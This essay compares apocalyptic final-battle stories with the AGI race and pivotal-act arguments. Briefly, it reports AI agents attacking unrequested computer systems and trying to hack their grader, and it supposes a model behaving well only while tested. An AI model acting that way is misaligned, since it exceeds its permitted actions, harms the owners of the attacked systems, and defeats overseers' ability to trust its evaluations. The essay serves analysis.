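# The final battle in apocalyptic thought, the AI race and the pivotal act

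## What is being compared, and why?

The final-battle motif is the story of one last conflict between good and evil that decides the course of history. It runs through Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, and versions of it appear in other religions and some political movements. Critics of the AI industry and some scholars of religion see the same story in two arguments about artificial intelligence. The race argument is that the United States and its allies must build the most powerful AI before their rivals do. The pivotal-act argument is that whoever first builds such AI safely must use it to take one action large enough to stop anyone else from building a version that kills everybody.

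In the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, Satan gathers the nations for battle and they surround the city of the holy ones. The Holy See's *New American Bible* (2002) reads: "But fire came down from heaven and consumed them." In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the race argument: "The free world must prevail over the authoritarian powers in this race." The slogan for the pivotal-act argument is "burn all GPUs", GPUs being the chips on which developers train and run AI systems. People who use the slogan mean it as a rough measure of how much power such an act would take, and don't advocate doing it.

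Each line contains a single contest or stroke, and the hope that the danger will be over afterwards. The differences are equally clear. In Revelation, the fire comes from heaven and the people in the city do nothing. In the War Scroll, an ancient Jewish text translated in COJS's *The Scroll of the War of the Sons of Light*, the faithful do fight, but God's hand decides the last round. Aschenbrenner is urging on people who could lose. The slogan about GPUs involves only hardware and no enemy army.

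### Eschatology, apocalyptic, millennialism

*Millenarianism*, Svenungsson's encyclopedia article on the theology of the subject, treats the main terms as nested categories. Eschatology is the broadest and covers any doctrine about the last things. Apocalypticism is a kind of eschatology marked by historical determinism (the course of history is fixed in advance), a conviction that the present age is about to reach its crisis, and the belief that evil will face judgment and good will triumph. The adjective "apocalyptic" describes writings or beliefs that claim to reveal how this will happen, and comes from a Greek word meaning "unveiling". Everyday English uses "apocalypse" for the catastrophe alone, leaving out the believers' view that the catastrophe leads to something better.

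Millennialism is named after the thousand years in Revelation 20 when Christ reigns with the martyrs. Svenungsson, who prefers the variant "millenarianism", limits the term to beliefs that draw on that passage and a few others in the New Testament. Scholars who compare religions need a broader definition. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, defines millennialism as "belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation". Believers expect that the faithful will enjoy well-being and be freed from the unpleasant limits of the human condition, on earth or in heaven. A divine or superhuman agent will bring this about, alone or with the help of people who follow its plan. The historian Norman Cohn had earlier required that the salvation be collective, earthly, imminent, total and brought about by agencies regarded as supernatural. Wessinger loosened these criteria because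 scholars of new religious movements kept finding groups that failed one or another of them but clearly belonged in the same category.

Whether a hope about AI counts as millenarian depends on how broadly the term is defined. Svenungsson's usage requires the hope to draw on the biblical texts, which excludes any other hope about AI, whatever its content. Wessinger's definition includes groups that expect rescue by flying saucer, as John J. Collins notes in CDAMM's *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, an entry in a dictionary of apocalyptic movements. If extraterrestrials can serve as the superhuman agent, a sufficiently capable machine perhaps can too. The same dictionary's general entry, CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), is broader still and includes secular political movements, especially those that borrow religious themes. So when a scholar calls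 some talk about AI "millennialist", the label may reflect something distinctive about the talk or only the breadth of the definition.

Not every millennialist expects a battle. In what Wessinger calls catastrophic millennialism, humanity is in constant decline and a superhuman agent destroys the world as we know it before making a new one. The final battle appears mostly in this kind of millennialism. In progressive millennialism, people follow a divine or superhuman plan to improve the world until salvation arrives. Wessinger coined the category after studying Annie Besant, a British reformer in India who awaited a "World Teacher" whose message would make a new civilization possible. Progressive millennialism can also be deadly. Wessinger counts Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved to death, as a revolutionary case. Some readers take even the battle in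 Revelation as symbolic, and the notes in the Holy See's edition describe it that way.

Avertive apocalypticism, the belief that people can prevent a foretold catastrophe, is another type, obscure but relevant to AI. Wessinger's examples include a church whose members chanted invocations to hold disaster off. Collins finds the pattern untypical of ancient Jewish apocalypses, though in one of the Sibylline Oracles a baptism of repentance might avert the coming judgment. People who warn about AI nearly always predict disaster unless somebody acts, and they give the warning to bring that action about. In this respect they are closer to the chanting church than to Revelation, where the ending is fixed.

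### AGI, superintelligence, alignment, catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. According to Lawfare's summary, Aschenbrenner uses the term for AI that can do complex knowledge work, and in 2024 he expected AI to reach that level as soon as 2027. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. As of December 2026, AI agents regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and AI has settled mathematical questions that had been open for generations. The leading laboratories use AI for a growing share of their own research.

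That last fact bears on the step from AGI to superintelligence. If AI can do the work of an AI researcher, a laboratory can run many copies day and night to design better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Aschenbrenner calls this the intelligence explosion and thinks it could take AI from roughly human level to far superhuman in months, ending with billions of automated scientists and engineers. At that speed, a small early lead becomes enormous, and it begins to make sense to speak of a single decisive moment. If the process takes decades instead, there will be many such moments, and the loser of one can recover in the next.

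Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Developers adjust a system until its behavior scores well in training and tests, but it can score well for reasons that stop holding once it grows more capable or meets an untested situation. A system that understood it was being tested might behave well only until the test ended. Those who worry most add that developers can observe a weak system's failure and try again, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

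An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The definition includes the second outcome because people could survive and still lose nearly everything worth having. AI could lead to either outcome. An unaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, or a dictator might use an aligned one to stay in power permanently. Aschenbrenner points out that no past dictatorship was permanent, but argues that obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detection could remove the usual ways in which such regimes end. AI might also help people invent weapons that kill on a scale nobody can control, which he considers, judging by history, the greatest existential risk from AGI.

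Much of the race argument rests on fear of the dictator, so it matters a great deal who builds advanced AI first. The pivotal-act argument comes mainly from fear of the unaligned machine, which makes a careless ally as dangerous as a careless enemy. The two arguments can conflict, since hurrying to beat a rival leaves less time for alignment. Aschenbrenner recognizes this, and wants a lead of two years rather than two months partly so that the leader can use some of it to work on safety.

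### Likeness of form, descent and discredit

People who bring up the apocalypse in arguments about AI tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the religious and AI stories share a form. The second is that the AI story descends from the religious one, through people, books or habits of thought. The third is that the likeness is a reason to doubt the AI arguments. The first claim does not by itself establish either of the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

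Likeness of form is the easiest to test. A reader can check the AI texts for each feature of the religious story: sides divided by good and evil, an enemy with whom no settlement is possible, one decisive encounter, a lasting result, victory assured by a higher power, and ordinary rules suspended for the fight. A partial match still shows some likeness, but the shared features may have other sources. Two companies bidding for one contract, for example, have opposed sides and a decisive day for reasons unrelated to Revelation.

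Showing that one idea descends from another takes documentary evidence. Historians have already had this dispute about another supposed heir of apocalyptic thought, the political utopias of the twentieth century, and Svenungsson recounts it. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith traced a line from Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, through Lessing, Hegel and Marx to the Third International and the Third Reich. The likeness was easy to see, but evidence of influence was much harder to find. Löwith had not read Joachim at first hand, and when the theologian Henri de Lubac looked into the German Romantics, he found little evidence that they had either (Schelling was the exception, and he noticed the affinity late in life). Hans Blumenberg, another philosopher, granted the parallels but denied that they proved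 anything about where modern ideas came from. In his view, later ages inherit old problems more than old beliefs, and their answers resemble earlier ones because they respond to similar questions.

In 2018, however, Matthias Riedl, a scholar of Joachim, reconstructed a real but indirect chain of transmission. Radical Franciscans began turning Joachim's gradual transition between ages into something more like an uprising, later rebels passed on the revised version, and early Communist writers then adopted Joachim and the Reformation radical Thomas Müntzer as their forerunners. By then, in Riedl's phrase, the self-declared heirs had only "an idea about the ideas" of the abbot. There was some descent, but it took a historian working from texts to show it, and it was not the descent Löwith had in mind. Anyone who holds that the AI arguments come from Christian apocalyptic needs to document a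 similar chain.

To say that the comparison discredits the arguments is a different sort of claim, because it concerns whether they are any good. In Revelation 16, an angel empties a bowl on the sun and people burn in the heat (USCCB's *Revelation*, on the website of the American Catholic bishops). A climatologist who forecasts lethal heat waves describes a similar scene. We would check the forecast against temperature records and physics, not by counting its resemblances to Revelation. Even proof that the forecast descended from Revelation would not settle whether it was right. Johannes Kepler looked for laws of planetary motion because he believed that God had built harmony into the heavens, and he correctly found that the planets move in ellipses.

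A more careful version of the discredit claim is that people's confidence in the AI story would be worth less as testimony if someone could show that they accept it because the plot is old and satisfying, and would accept it whatever the evidence. Somebody would still have to examine whether the premises about AI are true. The word "millenarian" can also be used to attack opponents. CenSAMM's entry notes that liberal writers have used such language to present rival ideologies of the left and the right as fanatical, so calling a view millenarian should not substitute for an argument against it.

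### Why it matters in practice

Governments now act on the race argument. On July 23, 2025, the White House released an AI policy titled "Winning the Race". It opens by stating that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted by Asia Times, and calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the rival as China and the stake as national security. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions. According to *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the Commerce and State Departments are to work with industry on exporting American AI. Katten also reports the White House's promise that winning will bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". That does sound like collective salvation, but politicians have long promised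 golden ages, so the phrase is weak evidence of apocalyptic thought. The argument has attracted private money too. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

A government's next move depends heavily on whether it thinks it can reach a settlement with its rival. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if both powers understood what superintelligence could do, each would see what it could gain by breaking out of the agreement and would expect the other to do so. He concludes that the democracies must get well ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else, as the United States did with nuclear nonproliferation. If he is right, a government that waits for a treaty throws away the lead it needs, but if he is wrong, following his advice helps to create the neck-and-neck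 race that he himself thinks would leave no margin for safety. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) cites analysts who fear the second mistake and warn that the two countries risk driving all of humanity "off a cliff".

The old story could do damage here, or it could be harmless. In a final battle nobody negotiates with the other side, because the other side is evil and the aim is to defeat it. A reader who accepts the race argument in that form has ruled out a treaty without looking at any evidence about China, verification or either government's incentives. The governments have not treated the question as closed. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI security at the White House on September 24, 2026, though Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, guessed that Xi might respond to any request to slow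 down by telling the Americans to get their own AI under control.

The practical question is more pressing for the pivotal act, because no one else has to agree to the act. A company or government that held the first AGI could decide for everyone else, possibly within months and possibly in secret, that the time for such an act had come. Whether its leaders should plan for that moment depends on how likely it is to come and on how planning would affect them and their rivals in the meantime.

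## How does the last battle work in apocalyptic texts and movements?

In Revelation, which describes the best-known last battle, the faithful neither choose the day nor fight. In the War Scroll, they have weapons, trumpets and a war that lasts decades, and in Zoroastrian tradition they volunteer for the war before they are born. Later believers have sometimes concluded that they had to do the fighting themselves.

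### Revelation

The word "Armageddon" appears once in the Bible, in Revelation 16, and nobody fights there. An angel empties the sixth of seven bowls of God's fury, the Euphrates dries up, and demonic spirits that look like frogs gather the kings of the whole world at Armageddon. *The Sixth Bowl (16:12-16)*, in the IVP New Testament Commentary Series, says, "Troops are assembled, but nothing happens." Another angel then empties the seventh bowl, a voice announces that it is done, and an earthquake and hailstones of about a hundred pounds follow.

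The name Armageddon means "Mountain of Megiddo". Armies had fought many times at the town of Megiddo, so the USCCB notes take it as a symbol of the final rout of evil. But there was no Mount Megiddo. The IVP New Testament Commentary Series volume suggests that John, the writer of Revelation, may have chosen a nonexistent place to signal that the battle would not be real.

The battle in Revelation comes in chapter 19. A rider on a white horse comes out of heaven, and armies in clean linen ride behind him. They face the kings of the earth and the beast, a monster that many scholars take to represent Roman power. Before the battle, an angel invites the birds to eat the dead. The beast and its false prophet are thrown alive into a pool of burning sulfur. The rider kills everyone else on their side with a sword that comes out of his mouth, while his armies, in the USCCB text, only follow him.

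The war resumes in Revelation 20. An angel chains Satan for a thousand years, after which he is released and gathers the nations around the holy city. Fire from heaven ends this war before any fighting, and the devil joins the beast in the sulfur forever. Revelation therefore seems to contain two last battles, though interpreters disagree about whether they are really separate. The notes in USCCB's *Chapter 20* trace the names of Satan's allies, Gog and Magog, to Ezekiel 38 and 39, and the notes on the earlier battle trace the feast of the birds to Ezekiel 39 as well. Some readers conclude from this shared source that John is describing one battle twice.

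Christians have a part in the victory. Palmer (2023), in *Why is John's Apocalypse so Bloody?*, points to Revelation 12:11, where the church conquers the dragon through the blood of the Lamb (Christ) and through its own testimony. The New Testament scholar Richard Bauckham argued in *The Book of Revelation as a Christian War Scroll* (1988) that John used Jewish holy-war traditions to describe this participation. The faithful bear witness without taking up arms, and die for it if necessary.

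### The War Scroll

In the War Scroll, the Sons of Light are armed with swords. Their enemy is the army of Belial, a devil figure, along with a nation called the Kittim. The scroll was found in a cave at Qumran, near the Dead Sea, and the main copy dates from around the end of the first century BCE. Davies (1992), in *War Rule (1QM)*, thinks that by then the Kittim could only be the Romans.

The Sons of Light fight Belial's army in seven engagements, and each side wins three of the first six. Angels fight alongside the Sons of Light, and God strengthens the infantry when they lose heart, but the sides are still tied after six engagements. In the seventh, God's own hand destroys Belial, his angels and his men.

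The effort is very well organized, though. Whole columns of the scroll deal with formations, equipment and the ages at which men may serve in the infantry and cavalry. Priests direct every maneuver by trumpet, and each trumpet carries its own inscription. The retreat trumpet is to read "God has gathered" in the COJS translation. Women, children and anyone ritually unfit must stay out of the camp.

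The scroll also describes a much longer war of forty years. The whole congregation fights together for six of them. For another twenty-nine, it sends out divisions against one nation after another, beginning with a year against Mesopotamia and ending with ten years each against the descendants of Ham and Japheth, two of Noah's sons. The remaining five are sabbath years, when biblical law requires rest, so the leaders may not even call men up.

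Scholars disagree about how the seven engagements fit into the forty years. Schultz, in *Dead Sea Scrolls Spotlight*, puts the decisive battle against the Kittim first, followed by a long war that continues until Israel has conquered the entire world. Davies finds the connection between the two unclear. The short battle is between light and darkness, while the long war is between Israel and the nations, and he suspects an editor combined separate sources.

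It is also unclear whether anyone meant to use the scroll as a plan. It is structured like a Greek military manual, and the archaeologist Yigael Yadin took it as practical preparation for a war with Rome. But in the scroll the enemy falls or flees at set points, which real enemies seldom do. Regev (2025), in *Trumpets and Epitaphs*, compares its descriptions of weapons to a museum exhibition and reads the military columns mainly as a picture of war as sacred ritual. A community could have copied these regulations without intending to attack the Romans.

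### The Zoroastrian renewal of the world

Zoroastrianism, the religion of ancient Iran, has a more complete account of how evil ends, but the fullest version comes from a late text, the *Bundahishn*, a Middle Persian compilation that took shape around the ninth century CE from older material. Before the war begins, Ohrmazd, the good creator, offers peace to Ahriman, the evil spirit. If Ahriman helps and praises the good creation, he will become immortal. Ahriman takes the offer for weakness and refuses. Ohrmazd then proposes limiting the war to nine thousand years, and Ahriman accepts without realizing that a time limit guarantees his defeat.

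Before human beings have bodies, Ohrmazd asks their spirits whether they would rather have his protection forever or enter the world, fight evil and receive perfect bodies at the end. They choose to fight. For most people, fighting means a life of good thoughts, words and deeds, though some Zoroastrian texts also foretell battles between armies.

Zoroastrians call the final renewal of the world Frashokereti, or "making wonderful". In the last days a savior raises the dead. Fire melts the metal in the mountains, and everybody walks through a river of it, which feels like warm milk to the righteous and like molten metal to the wicked. Each of the great divine beings seizes an opposing demon. Good Mind, for example, takes Evil Mind. Ahriman and the demon of greed hold out longest, until Ohrmazd comes into the world as a priest and overpowers them with a ritual. The metal burns the corruption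 out of hell, and the world becomes immortal.

The humans on the losing side fare much better here than in Revelation or the War Scroll. The demons cannot be reconciled, but the molten metal purifies wicked humans as well as hurting them, and they join everyone else in the renewed world.

### Where the motif comes from

The biblical battles draw on a much older plot that scholars call the combat myth. In Palmer's summary, a dragon or serpent challenges the gods and takes over the cosmos. One god, usually a storm god, kills it, becomes king and restores order. The god is Marduk in the Babylonian poem *Enuma Elish*, Baal in tablets from Ugarit in Syria, and Zeus in Greece. Human rulers across the ancient Near East presented themselves as counterparts of the dragon-slayer.

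Hermann Gunkel, a German biblical scholar, connected this plot with Revelation in 1895. He argued that chapter 12, in which a dragon waits to devour a newborn child who is to rule the nations, drew substantially on *Enuma Elish*. Palmer considers Gunkel's work dated and too dependent on that one poem. In 1976 Adela Yarbro Collins argued more broadly that Revelation as a whole takes its main plot and themes from the combat myth, and most scholars have accepted this. Fewer have accepted her proposal that John modeled chapter 12 on a Greek story in which the serpent Python pursues Leto, the mother of Apollo.

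The combat myth explains the dragon, the duel and the throne, but not why the battle is the last one. Order in these stories needs continual defending. In the texts from Ugarit, the goddess Anat cuts Death to pieces, and seven years later Death is back and fighting Baal. The Babylonians recited *Enuma Elish* every new year.

In *Cosmos, Chaos and the World to Come* (1993), the historian Norman Cohn credited the Iranian prophet Zoroaster with turning an endless struggle into one that would end once, in total victory. He thought Jewish and then Christian writers had picked up the idea from Iran. Some evidence for his view comes from outside the late Persian books. Plutarch, a Greek writer of around 100 CE, cites the fourth-century BCE historian Theopompus for a Persian belief that two gods would rule by turns and then fight, until the underworld failed and people lived happily. So some such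 story was circulating well before anyone wrote the War Scroll, where the two sides also take turns winning.

That makes borrowing possible but doesn't prove it. Historians' dates for Zoroaster differ by most of a thousand years, and Jewish writers had their own battles to draw on. Scholars also disagree about which layer of the War Scroll is oldest. One argued that it was the war of light against darkness. Davies argued that a war of Israel against its neighbors came first and that later editors recast it as good against evil. If Davies is right, the idea developed partly within Judaism, as people turned an enemy they already had into a cosmic one.

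### Radical dualism and cosmic war

Scholars have seen similar promotions in living movements. In *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, Wessinger (2000) calls this outlook radical dualism, the view that the world is a "battleground between good and evil, God and Satan, us and them". When she drafted the chapter, she thought radical dualism was inherent in catastrophic millennialism, in which a superhuman agent must destroy the old world. She had expected progressive millennialism to be peaceful.

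The Great Leap Forward and other cases changed Wessinger's mind. Contributors to a volume she edited described the Khmer Rouge and the Nazis as revolutionary movements that believed in progress. About two million people died under the Khmer Rouge, which killed those it saw as obstructing a communist salvation. Wessinger now finds radical dualism and conspiracy theories about internal and external enemies in both catastrophic and progressive revolutionary movements. This makes sense because people who are sure that history is moving their way need an explanation when it stalls, and they can always blame sabotage.

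Most people with a dualistic outlook never hurt anyone. As Wessinger points out, many religious people wage their war with prayer, faith and worship. Opponents can also make matters worse, as in 1993, when federal agents assaulted the Branch Davidians, a sect near Waco, Texas. Their leader, David Koresh, had prophesied a violent end, and the assault made his prophecies look true. Wessinger's studies are good evidence of how violence develops once a group is under pressure, but not of how often dualism leads to violence, since she chose most of the cases because people had died.

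Mark Juergensmeyer, a sociologist of religion, studied the subject by interviewing militants. He uses the term "cosmic war" for a worldly conflict that people imagine as part of a larger struggle between good and evil. Mahmud Abouhalima, convicted for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, told him in prison that a war between good and evil was going on and insisted that Juergensmeyer couldn't see it. When Juergensmeyer asked whether people blew up buildings to make that point, Abouhalima replied, "Now you see." The exchange appears in the SSRC interview *Cosmic war on a global scale*.

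Juergensmeyer (1991), in *Sacrifice and cosmic war*, traces such images to a longing for order. Religion affirms that the world has an order despite appearances, and violence is the most disorderly thing there is, so religious language keeps returning to violence to tame it. This usually works. During the Gulf War of 1991, for example, an American television preacher wore desert battle fatigues to warn viewers that the devil had invaded their minds, presumably without moving them to violence. Juergensmeyer argues that religious violence becomes real when believers confuse the cosmic war with a struggle in society.

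He also noticed that the battles in the Bible and the Hindu epics are mostly between "us" and "them", the known and the unknown, rather than moral contests. In the *Mahabharata*, the two sides are cousins. A story can therefore include a great sacred war without dividing the sides into good and evil. The enemy in modern cosmic wars is often vague as well. The Sikh militant Jernail Singh Bhindranwale told his followers that religion was under attack from all sides and in many forms, but he didn't explain who was behind the attacks.

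Juergensmeyer avoids the phrase "religious violence" because it suggests that religion causes violence, which he doesn't believe "for a moment". He attributes violence to social, political and economic causes. Religion gives it "a structure of justification and meaning", and this can change how people fight. People who believe they are fighting God's war can keep fighting however often they are defeated. When Juergensmeyer told Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, a leader of the Palestinian movement Hamas, that suicide bombings would never defeat Israel's army, Rantisi answered that success might take until his great-grandchildren's time. "We cannot lose," he said. "This is God's war."

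The Sikh uprising in India supports the warning about causes. It was extremely violent in the 1980s and collapsed after about a decade. Police pressure played a part, but in an SSRC interview Juergensmeyer gives most of the credit to villagers who stopped supporting the militants. A few years later, the brother of one dead fighter was a village head, working with the government to get a road improved. The Sikh scriptures had not changed, so they can't have been what kept the war going.

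States use these images too. According to an essay from Baylor University (2023), Julia Ward Howe's "Battle Hymn of the Republic" draws on Revelation 19:15, where the rider treads the wine press of God's wrath, and President George W. Bush's speeches about the war on terrorism contain similar themes. In Revelation the rider does the treading himself, while Howe's hymn was for the Union army.

### Müntzer at Frankenhausen

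Thomas Müntzer, the Reformation radical whom early Communists later claimed as a forerunner, made a similar substitution and acted on it. In July 1524 he preached to Duke John of Saxony on Daniel 2, where a stone smashes a statue that stands for the kingdoms of the world. He urged the rulers to turn their swords on the enemies of the gospel, and warned that God would take the swords away if they refused. They did not do so, and by the following spring he had joined a revolt already under way, the German Peasants' War.

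Most of the rebels wanted fairly ordinary changes. The Twelve Articles, their best-known list of demands, called for an end to serfdom, lower rents, access to the woods and the right to choose their own pastors. Müntzer saw the revolt as something larger. In April 1525 he wrote to his followers in Allstedt that they should strike while the fire was hot, show no pity and not let their swords grow cold. To reassure them, he quoted 2 Chronicles 20, which says that the battle is not theirs but God's. In that chapter the army of Judah never has to fight, because it marches out singing and finds that its enemies have already killed each other, but Müntzer used the promise to support an order to start fighting. Davies cites the same chapter as part of the tradition behind the War Scroll.

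In May Müntzer brought about three hundred men to Frankenhausen, in Thuringia, where several thousand rebels had gathered. Gideon used the same number of men to defeat an army in the Book of Judges, and Müntzer had been signing letters with "the sword of Gideon". The princes Philip of Hesse and George of Saxony arrived with cavalry and cannon. The rebels wrote that they had not come to shed blood and would leave the princes alone if the princes also wanted divine justice. The princes demanded that the rebels hand over Müntzer, and the rebels refused.

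On May 15 a ring of light appeared around the sun. The rebels' banner had a rainbow on it, and Müntzer told them that the sign in the sky meant victory. Then the princes' guns opened fire, and the rebels ran for the town. About five thousand of them died, by the usual estimates, and perhaps half a dozen of the princes' men. Soldiers found Müntzer hiding in a house. His captors tortured him and beheaded him on May 27. The story that he promised to catch the cannonballs in his sleeves comes from an account written by his enemies and published soon afterward.

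Cohn made Müntzer a central figure in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957). Historians who stress rents and serfdom give him a smaller part in the revolt, and they have a point, since people rebelled across large areas where he had no influence. This fits Juergensmeyer's view that religion gives a conflict meaning without being its sole cause. Religion may still have mattered a good deal at Frankenhausen, where several thousand badly armed people had to decide whether to hand over Müntzer or face artillery.

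### The six features

The list of six features of the final-battle motif is this report's own, compiled from the texts and studies above. Wessinger calls the division into good and evil sides radical dualism. That division usually comes with an enemy with whom no settlement is possible, but the impossibility of settlement needs a separate test because even Ohrmazd and Ahriman could agree on a time limit. The single decisive encounter comes from the combat myth, to which Cohn thought Zoroaster had added a lasting result. Victory assured by a higher power appears in all three traditions and in Rantisi's answer.

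The idea that the last battle suspends ordinary rules comes more from the movements than from the scriptures. David Cook, a historian of Islam whom Wessinger quotes, found that many radical Muslims considered themselves pure victims and therefore "even outside any moral or ethical law". Müntzer's instruction to show no pity is another example.

| Feature | Revelation 19–20 | War Scroll | *Bundahishn* | Müntzer, 1525 |
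|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides divided by good and evil | Yes | Yes, perhaps added to an older national war | Yes, but wicked humans are purified | Yes for Müntzer; many rebels had everyday grievances |
| No settlement possible | Yes | Yes | Ahriman refuses peace but accepts a time limit | Müntzer urged no pity; the rebels tried to negotiate |
| One decisive encounter | Two, unless John tells one battle twice | The seventh engagement, though decades of war may follow | A set of duels and a ritual after a very long war | Rebels hoped for one at Frankenhausen |
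| Lasting result | Yes, after the second battle | Yes | Yes | Expected |
| Victory assured by a higher power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expected |
| Ordinary rules suspended | No | No, sabbath and purity rules still apply | No | Yes |

For Müntzer, the table shows what he and the rebels believed or hoped, since they lost the battle. None of the three texts has all six features. In Revelation the faithful do no fighting, so they have no rules of war to suspend, and the War Scroll has unusually many rules for its army. An argument about AI could therefore lack a feature or two and still resemble a last battle as closely as these texts do. Hopes of preventing or delaying the end, such as avertive apocalypticism or belief in the katechon, the "restrainer" of 2 Thessalonians, fit the list less well, because holding off a disaster need not settle history.

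## Does the race to build AGI have the form of a last battle?

The race argument describes a contest that resembles a last battle in having a finish line and a prize that might last forever, but it does not promise victory. Its proponents fear losing, expect engineers and investors to do most of the competing, and often expect the race to end with a deal. Whether they see the other side as evil and beyond settlement depends on how they portray China, not on the form of the contest.

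### The argument, step by step

The argument for racing to build AGI is that AI will speed up AI research, so a small lead may become an overwhelming one. Whoever holds that lead will set the terms for everyone else, so the better side has to get there first. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine and point out that it also assumes whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. People who reject that assumption think the AI itself would end up dominant, whichever side built it.

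*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the speedup in a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. It measures AI's help with a multiplier. At 1.5, a laboratory makes as much progress on its algorithms in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. By the late summer of 2027, OpenBrain has reached 25, and DeepCent, two months behind, has reached 10. At those rates, OpenBrain's lead grows every month by another fifteen months of unaided human research. Nobody knows the real figures in advance, but a speedup of this kind no longer seems far-fetched. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI laboratories, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better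 at building its successors.

The value of a small lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two teams improve at the same rate, with one eight weeks behind. If AI doubles in capability once a year, the leader's system is about 11 percent better. If it doubles every week, the leader's system is 256 times better. Capability has no agreed unit, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The second team is still only eight weeks behind, however, and will catch up if progress runs into limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect such limits. In their example, research that would take humans five to ten years to reach them takes about 18 to 37 days when it runs 100 times faster. A short lead therefore gives a temporary advantage, which becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the others or has resources, such as chips, that they can't match.

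In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing usually avoid the term, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a decisive economic and military advantage. These may be much smaller advantages than the one Bostrom described, since a country can have military superiority for decades while its rivals go on governing themselves and building weapons.

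Aschenbrenner's main illustration in *Situational Awareness* is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a lead of twenty or thirty years in military technology. In a ground war of a hundred hours, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find the submarines, tiny drones would sabotage the missiles, and interceptors would stop whatever was left. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead wins battles, but weaker evidence that it brings domination, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

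AI has already had some strategic effects. After Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview upset the cybersecurity world, Amodei wrote that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". But disabling a nuclear arsenal would still take far more than finding holes in software.

Setting the terms for everyone could also mean several things. Aschenbrenner would have the United States enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies that would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, describes the bad version. If one country's military owned what he calls a "country of geniuses in a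 datacenter", everyone else would be like mice at war with humans, and the result could be a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

### The race in Washington

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress endorsed the argument's conclusion. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

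The recommendation would be an unusual prophecy. It does not mention an intelligence explosion or what the country should do after the program succeeds, and the next item on the list would end a customs exemption for imports worth less than $800.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is similar. In the foreword, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Yet the plan never mentions AGI or the risk of losing control of superhuman AI, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion "overblown and unlikely to happen". David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, said Americans should not accept China outcompeting them in AI and reaping the economic and military benefits. Much the same argument could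 be made about other industries, such as shipbuilding. These officials want the United States to come first, but they don't expect the intelligence explosion that would make its lead permanent.

In September 2026, Trump was still talking about winning. He responded to talk of a slowdown with "a storm of Truth Social posts", as Leavy (2026) puts it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy thinks the president was right. TIME had earlier described the administration as skeptical that AI might escape human control. Current and former White House insiders saw losing the country's technological lead to China as a bigger danger.

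Amodei takes the catastrophe seriously and has changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed. In January 2026 he still wrote of an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead, and called himself a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI. In September he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He cited the recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

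His plan begins with independent evaluators working inside every leading AI company. Anthropic has promised to accept them whatever its competitors do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

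Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work without losing the American lead in the race, and he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticized the plan.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

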